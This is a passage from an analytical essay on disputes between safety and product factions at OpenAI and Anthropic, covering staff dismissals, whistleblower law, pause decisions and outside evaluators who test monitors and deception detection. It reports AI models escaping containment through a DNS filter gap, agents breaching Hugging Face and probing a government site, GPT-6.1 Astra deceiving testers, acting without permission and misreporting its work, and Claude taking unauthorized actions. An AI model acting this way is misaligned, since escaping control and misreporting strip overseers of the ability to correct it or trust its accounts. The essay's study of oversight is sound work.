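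The audit of the Hugging Face breach reached lawmakers within weeks. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September that the company might have limited the audit, and that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar promise, so the audit was only one of several pressures on him.

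The bargaining model can illustrate how much such an ally might help the safety faction. In the original example, the safety faction loses 2 from a break and the product faction loses 8, and under a launch default they agree on a three-week pause. If an evaluator can back up the safety faction's warning, the product faction might lose 12 from a break, and the pause grows to five weeks. Suppose the company then dismisses someone for talking to evaluators, and the remaining staff stop doing so. The product faction's loss returns to 8, while fear of dismissal raises the safety faction's loss to 6, so the pause shrinks to one week. Justified dismissals could also have this effect if the remaining staff cannot tell what the offence was.

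A company still has legitimate reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders. A description of how agents escaped from a test environment could help someone attack that environment before engineers repair it. Records of a breach may include the victims' private data. METR also assesses Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so a careless remark about a training method could reach Anthropic without anyone intending it. An employee who decides alone which details are harmless may misjudge them, because few people know everything that makes a detail sensitive.

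On 22 September, shortly before the dismissals, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which was that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Security researchers commonly accept a similar delay when they find a flaw in software. The delay protects the public if the company uses it to fix the problem, but it also lets the company prepare its response before the problem becomes public.

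### The evaluators who arrived in November

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.

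The researchers' other fear, that auditors would get limited access, was more accurate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee hesitate to raise a concern about a manager.

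Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz explained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These terms give Apollo some protection against censorship but leave OpenAI in control of most informal contact between its staff and the assessors.

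Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the projects, which were voluntary, but agreed that they fell short of what Altman had promised. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused the restrictions. OpenAI had begun setting conditions for assessors before the dismissals became public, and might have chosen the same ones anyway.

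### Factional conflict or ordinary discipline?

If the dismissals were ordinary discipline, OpenAI would have punished similar breaches alike, such as a product manager telling a customer too much about an unreleased model. If they were factional, it would have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work or opinions its leaders disliked. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow anyone to compare the penalties it gave.

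Several facts favour OpenAI's account. All three researchers had publicly criticised the direction of AI development in September. Balesni put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10 per cent, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so. They kept their jobs for about three more weeks, and Tech Times UK found no reporting that connected these remarks with the dismissals. OpenAI then gave METR access to its largest training run, which a company trying to get rid of METR would be unlikely to do. Its leaders had also just stopped a training run and a release on safety grounds, so they were acting on at least some warnings.

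The case for a factional reading rests on who was dismissed and how. OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with the auditors about a month after they published an embarrassing report. It also dismissed a second person who had investigated the same breach. By the researchers' accounts, its explanations were brief and, in Korbak's case, only spoken. A written explanation of the rule would have better taught other staff what not to do, if that had been the aim.

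OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 followed a similar pattern. He was one of two researchers dismissed over alleged leaks, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about safety planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security and had been questioned about his team's loyalty to the company, as Mowshowitz recounted in *OpenAI #8*. This is only his side, and his case is disputed too. If both accounts are accurate, though, OpenAI has for years allowed less contact with outside researchers than some of its safety staff expected.

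Even on the researchers' account, the conflict was more plausibly between management and some of the safety staff, over who decides what outsiders may learn, than between a safety team and a product team. Nobody has identified a launch that the dismissals protected or a product manager who asked for them, and the head of safety was the person who dismissed Korbak. Both explanations could also be partly true, since a manager may be stricter about a real breach when the person responsible has become inconvenient. The public evidence does not establish either explanation, and the most important missing fact is what the three researchers shared or read.

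### Ryan Beiermeister and the sexual-content feature

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI involved a more familiar dispute about a product. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January. Her team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products and designed ways to enforce them. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT have erotic conversations with adults. She worried that it would harm some users, and doubted that the company could keep teenagers out or reliably block material about child abuse.

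OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures publicly leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the week the news came out. Her case is different because she did not choose to leave.

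Altman had promised the feature for December 2025, but OpenAI postponed it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Beiermeister lost her job, but the position she had defended prevailed within about three months. That makes it less likely that OpenAI removed her to clear the way for the launch, although its leaders may have changed their minds afterwards. Her case, like that of the three researchers, requires judging what happened to the policy separately from what happened to the person.

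### What whistleblower law protects

In most of the United States, including California, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove misconduct to dismiss the researchers. They would need to show that the company had acted for an illegal reason.

California created such a prohibition for AI companies in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract or company policy to stop them. The protection depends on three things:

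1. **Who reports.** The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify. A programme manager such as Wang might have to argue the point, and contractors and most product staff are outside the definition.

2. **What they report.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

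3. **Whom they tell.** The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Neither METR nor journalists are on that list, so SB 53 would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they concerned a catastrophic risk and OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. It would have protected him if OpenAI had dismissed him for giving the same evidence to a manager or the attorney general.

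The rules of proof are more favorable to employees. An employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees dismissed for mixed motives, because a company cannot win merely by showing that they breached its policies. It does not help an employee if the only contact in question was with an evaluator.

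SB 53 also requires the largest AI companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives safety staff a route to the board that does not depend on their manager, and partly meets a request in the 2024 right-to-warn letter. SB 53 covers dangers that break no other law but, unlike the letter's proposals, does not protect an employee who goes public after other routes have failed.

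An older state law, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers some cases that SB 53 does not. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. A product manager could rely on it, for example, to report illegal handling of customers' data. Neither law would clearly have covered Beiermeister's objections to adult mode, unless she had reasonable cause to believe that the feature would be illegal. The harm she feared was serious but fell well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

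In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect people who report dangers from AI to regulators or Congress. The European Union's whistleblower directive can also protect someone who goes public after official reports have produced no action, or when the danger is imminent, but it would rarely help a researcher in San Francisco.

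SB 53 also does not mention the evaluators who now work inside AI companies. The act probably would not protect an OpenAI employee for telling Apollo's team about a dangerous flaw, though it could protect the employee for telling a manager.

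## Anthropic, where safety-minded founders run the company

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not trust its leaders with such a powerful technology and thought those leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. In 2023, some OpenAI directors considered a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies.

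Disputes over pauses also arose at Anthropic, whose founders are safety-minded, which suggests that such disputes don't happen only because leaders care too little about danger. In 2026 the company dropped its main promise to pause, lost a researcher who warned the public about AI, and published a risk report that outside evaluators found too mild. It then delayed its next model.

### Who can stop a model

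Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shares some decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for models that could cause a catastrophe. The officer proposes changes to the policy, checks that teams follow it, receives employees' reports of breaches and alerts the board to serious ones. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. This gave the officer more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

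The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, so he both helped to lead the research and judged whether it was safe to continue. A safety officer of that rank is hard to ignore, but if he misjudges a danger, nobody of equal rank has the job of objecting.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually elect a majority of the board. It also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

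By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, critics doubted that the Trust could do much. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reported that the Trust could still override the company on safety, even to stop a release, but that the founders had reserved majority control over the board. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told The Verge that the trustees had no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee doubted that the Trust had "any meaningful power". The law professor Ann Lipton said that the trustees and the founders share the real power, and that people either trust them to balance society's interests or don't.

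The trustees also depend on managers to tell them when there is something to stop. If they tried to block a release against Amodei's wishes, staff and investors could side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman against its directors in 2023.

### How the promise to stop changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company borrowed the policy's numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

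Later versions were less strict. In May 2025, about a week before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard for such models to cover theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since these insiders are very difficult to stop, but the timing suggests that the launch date influenced the change.

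The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training even if its rivals did not. Kaplan told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

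Anthropic's old rule required it to pause if it failed to meet a standard, but the new rule requires a pause only if its leaders first agree on two debatable judgements. In the bargaining model, few threats could make up for this change of default from pausing to continuing.

No public evidence suggests that a product team demanded the change. The founders seem to have made it because pausing puts the company at a greater disadvantage when rivals keep going. A defender could argue that Anthropic might have broken the old promise under pressure anyway, in which case making a weaker one is at least more honest.

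### The August risk report and METR's findings

Once Anthropic had dropped the promise to stop, outsiders had to rely more on its risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also saw signs that its models were speeding up AI research. It did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Claude Mythos, but it was not slowing development in general.

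Anthropic had stopped some work that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents. It had also briefly paused its own tests and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Some of these pauses may have been under way in mid-August, when Anthropic was insisting that it did not need to slow down.

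METR, which had audited OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, then reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November.

METR would not have been surprised by progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that help from AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

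In a separate review, METR found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic soon accepted part of this finding, saying in a securities filing on 10 November that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

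Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since rivals would pay a great deal to learn how to double their pace, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's summary. The understatement may have been an honest mistake about a number that was changing quickly. Even so, founders who wanted an accurate picture of the danger had published one that was too mild, and an outside organisation had to correct it.

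### A resignation from the pretraining team

Jacob Coxon, the most prominent objector, resigned in September 2026. He came from the research staff, whose work a pause would interrupt, and had not worked on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was already pushing for mandatory national safety rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). New York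 City Council speaker Julie Menin then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council was considering a package of AI safety bills.

Safety staff have left too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to let their values govern their actions. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees.

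Some of Anthropic's harshest critics once saw it as an ally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters. Coxon spoke to the protesters, who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human help.

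An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had set out to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to that aim. Amodei (2026) gave an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Cyert and March would call such a practice a policy payment.

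Amodei admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also considered Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepted that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thought at other times it does not.

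The strategy helps explain why the conflict continues under these founders. A product manager usually opposes a pause because of revenue or a promised date, but Amodei can oppose a long pause on safety grounds, because he believes the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Safety staff who want to pause then have to argue against another view of how to make AI safe, which may be harder than arguing against a sales target.

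### The decision of 30 November 2026

Amodei announced three restrictions in his November essay.

| What stopped | Until when | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation of models, planned for November | January at the earliest | Other research, and sales of existing models |
| General release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) | When the filters that detect misuse have improved | Work on those models inside the company |
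| Use of each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable | 14 days after its training | The same research with older models |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the second restriction had already delayed some launches. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

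Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. By comparison, OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it. A transfer on Anthropic's scale leaves far fewer people to improve the next model.

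*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. OpenAI's training pauses that year and Anthropic's own in the summer had followed visible failures. After those pauses, the AI commentator Roon, whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, had urged companies to act "proactively" next time.

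If Amodei's account is right, the delay counts somewhat against the bargaining model's prediction that pauses follow visible incidents. But the summer's incidents were still recent, and METR had published its findings only weeks earlier. Rumours had also spread the weekend before that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts said some of the claims were probably overblown.

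Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

He asked Congress for stricter rules than he had adopted himself, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors. A law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which would ease the competitive pressure that employees of AI companies had described in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026).

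### How much time it buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. Staff can improve their methods and start the training run in January with better ones, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress.

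The waiting periods have a larger estimated effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their figures are not independent evidence.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
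| 60-day wait | — | — | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | — |

The first two columns show Lifland's medians if Anthropic or the whole industry applies the wait to every new model from now on. Amodei had argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not provide that much time.

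Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, he overstated the sacrifice as well as the benefit. A delay that sets Anthropic's research back three days shortens its research lead by only about three days. The product team could lose more, since customers might receive the next model up to six weeks late.

The delay could improve safety even if, as Lifland estimates, it does little to slow AI down. Amodei said the time was for protecting the new model from theft and improving its alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

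Lifland still called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. The two disagree mainly about how much time is needed. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and it would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek that agreement. On that view, the November announcement falls far short of what is needed.

### The share sale and $895 billion of commitments

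Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It had raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But in its securities filing of 2 November, it had disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, so the new money would cover about 12 per cent of them. It had also made an operating loss in the third quarter, despite revenue of $17 billion.

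To pay those bills, Anthropic has to keep selling models that customers prefer to its rivals'. A long halt to releases would therefore cost it much more than it would have cost the small research group of 2021. A delay to pretraining costs less, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or run other kinds of training. There is no public evidence of how Anthropic used those chips.

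In August, Heath (2026) found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed company did what OpenAI had just done. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) later reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have liked the caution, or concluded from the delay and the encryption rumours that Anthropic's technology was further ahead than they had thought. One day's trading is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The rise suggests that shareholders will tolerate a short delay to a model they have not seen, but it doesn't show that they would accept the withdrawal of one that earns money.

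### Has the dispute moved into the leadership?

There is no public record of Anthropic's founders disagreeing with one another about a pause. The leaders' open disagreements are with people who have left the company or never worked there. Krasner and Art would expect this, because leaders who chose one another and share an outlook have less to bargain about. Allison's Model I, in which a single decision-maker weighs benefits and drawbacks, therefore explains the November delay at least as well as factional bargaining does.

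But the founders have to resolve the conflict that divides safety and product teams at other companies, either among themselves or each in their own mind. Amodei wrote that there was "a real tension" between leading the field and not speeding it up. In February 2026 the leaders gave up a binding promise to stop, but in November they chose to delay even though no binding promise required it. Anthropic's safety staff may get a hearing more easily than OpenAI's did, but they depend more on a few people not changing their minds.

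The transfer of more than 100 employees may show whether senior leaders who used to build models ask for longer delays once they work on safety. It also gives the safety teams people who know how the models work and have the research staff's respect.

Outsiders cannot tell who proposed the six-week pause, whether anyone asked for six months, or whether the Responsible Scaling Officer and the trustees pressed for the delay or were only told about it. They also cannot easily check that the pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Coxon's resignation makes it more believable that an insider would speak up, but only a few employees may know the full training schedule.

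Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. When he announced the delay, he did not specify a test that the model's security or alignment must pass by then.

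## What the cases show about who wins

The table lists the main disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026. A threat here means any loss that one side could cause or credibly warn of.

| Dispute | Default | Who had the last word | Strongest threat for caution or oversight | Strongest threat on the other side | Public incident beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Launch | OpenAI's leaders | None known | Missing the launch date | No | Launch after one week of tests |
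| Launch: flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Launch | Not disclosed | None known | Losing an update that users liked | Only after launch | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| Launch: ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Launch | OpenAI's leaders | Worried staff and investors | None known | None known | Shelved |
| Launch: GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Wait, on paper | Altman or his appointee | Breaking a published policy | Lost sales | Yes, with other models | Some work paused, then a restricted release |
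| Launch: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Wait, on paper | Altman or his appointee | Researchers' objections | A missed launch | Yes, with other models | Cancelled |
| Training: OpenAI, July 2026 | Continue | Altman | Another breach | Lost research time | Yes | Two-week pause |
| Training: OpenAI, September 2026 | Continue | Altman | Another escape | Lost research time | Disclosed the same day | Four-week pause |
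| Training: Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Pause | Anthropic's leaders | None known | Rivals pulling ahead | No | Promise dropped |
| Training: Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start | Anthropic's leaders | None known | Rivals only months away | Not the cause, according to Amodei | Delay of at least six weeks |
| Resources: chips for Superalignment, 2023–24 | Refuse | OpenAI's research leaders | Individual resignations | None needed | No | Requests refused |
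| Rules: exit agreements, 2024 | Keep the ban on criticism | OpenAI's executives | Bad press and angry staff | Cancelled shares | Press report, no accident | Ban dropped |
| Rules: contact with outside evaluators, 2026 | Company decides | OpenAI's managers | A public letter | Dismissal | Yes | Three researchers dismissed |
| Leadership: Altman's job, 2023 | Altman stays out | The board on paper | The board's legal power | Nearly all staff leaving for Microsoft | No | Altman returned |

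### Launches, training and resources

Safety staff lost both GPT-4o disputes, but the cautious side did better in 2026. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was easier to stop than GPT-4o partly because of the evidence. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model deceived people in internal tests, acted without users' permission and misreported what it had done. Engineers can show a colleague a log of such behaviour, whereas the testers of the flattering GPT-4o update had only a feeling that something was off.

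The second was how much the product team would lose by waiting. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The product team therefore had plenty to sell without GPT-6.1, although it was giving up what Gangwar described as a major improvement in working without human help.

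GPT-6 Astra received the highest danger rating in OpenAI's framework, but the rating changed the terms of the launch much more than the date. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, 27 days after restricting work on it. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

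Training pauses mostly set safety staff against research staff, because customers can go on using the existing models. A few weeks of training are therefore easier to give up than a launch customers expect. OpenAI even abandoned the training run from which a model had escaped in September and planned a new one with more alignment work, as the newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Permanent limits on training have been less successful. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, then chose nine months later to delay a single model.

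The safety side's position has changed most in resources. In 2024 a safety team of about 25 could not get the chips it asked for. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its summer incidents, according to 北京商报. The company later reassigned more than 100 technical staff who had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). But leaders can reverse these transfers, so they are evidence of what the leaders currently want rather than of the safety team's own power.

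Safety staff have done worst in disputes over what they may tell outsiders. They won the dispute over exit agreements, but product staff had shares at stake too.

### The five predictions

The first prediction, that the default favours the side that holds it, was right about both GPT-4o disputes and the refusals of chips. The default also helped the cautious side over GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the model's development as its framework required, but this lasted only until OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards good enough. The prediction fails for the 2023 board, which held the default and lost, and for the three training pauses of 2026, when continuing was the default and the companies stopped anyway. Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of these to explain, because no threat is publicly known. A default probably decides the outcome when the chief executive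 has no strong opinion and matters much less otherwise.

Only one successful threat supports the second prediction, that threats to resign succeed only when they are collective and costly. The staff who threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft won within two days, while the resignations of Jan Leike at OpenAI and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic did not change any launch or training date, as far as outsiders know. No safety faction has made a collective threat, so nobody knows whether one would work. The July 2026 statement on pacing came closest in size, with signatories from different teams and ranks, but they made no threat. Critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

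Nearly every pause in the table fits the third prediction, that compromise takes the form of short or partial pauses. This is weak support because a two-week pause may be a bargain between people who wanted none and people who wanted two months, or it may have lasted only as long as the repairs took. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the shelving of adult mode count somewhat against the prediction.

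The fourth, that visible incidents strengthen the case for stopping, has a mixed record. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after users complained, and its first training pause followed the Hugging Face breach. But private test results led to the restrictions on Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's second pause is harder to classify. A model escaped from its training environment on 20 September, and outsiders learned of it only when OpenAI announced the pause on the 25th. By then OpenAI's agents were attracting outside attention. Condon reported that the evaluator Transluce had found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

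A weaker version of the prediction may still hold: one public accident makes leaders take later private warnings more seriously. OpenAI had not paused training over safety before the Hugging Face breach, and in the three months afterwards it acted on several private warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the year's unexpected behaviour as forcing companies to rethink some of their assumptions about safety. The effect, if real, might fade after a year without such an accident.

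The cases support the first half of the fifth prediction, that factions fight over information, better than anything else on the list. Sutskever hid a memo from Altman, OpenAI tied departing employees' shares to their silence, and evaluators negotiated over what they could publish. The second half, that companies punish staff more for going outside than for complaining internally, is almost untested. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is the only direct comparison. By his account, OpenAI gave him a warning for a memo to the board and later dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. That matches the prediction, but the second penalty might have been harsher because he had already been warned.

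### Three rival explanations

Factional bargaining is only one way to explain these results. A company may instead have weighed costs as if it were one person (Allison's Model I), its routines may have run as designed (Model II), or its chief executive may have decided regardless of what the teams wanted, as Krasner thought presidents did.

| Explanation | Case it fits best | Observation that would favour it over factional bargaining |
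|---|---|---|
| A unified company weighing costs | OpenAI's July 2026 pause | Safety, research and product staff independently proposed about the same length of pause |
| Routines running as designed | GPT-6 Astra's restricted release | The same test result leads to the same action after the people in charge change |
| A chief executive who decides | Anthropic's November 2026 delay | The decision changes when the chief executive's opinion does, although neither team has gained or lost leverage |

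The first of these observations was probably written down, because somebody must have proposed a date before OpenAI resumed training on 23 October. A four-week pause looks like a compromise if safety staff asked for eight weeks and research staff for none, but if both asked for about four, there was little to bargain over. OpenAI has not published the proposals or the estimates of danger behind them.

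The September escape tested OpenAI's rule that staff should clear a security alarm within 30 minutes or pause the activity. On 20 September a model doing a search task found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training task, according to 新京报, in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the automatic shutdown had failed.

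If the 30-minute rule covered this alarm, staff missed the limit by about two hours. They may have argued over whether to stop, which would suggest bargaining, or the switch may just not have worked. Five days later OpenAI stopped training all its most advanced models, which was much more than the rule required. A routine explains the quick alarm fairly well, but someone had to decide on the wider pause. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, which would have given any chief executive a reason to go beyond the routine.

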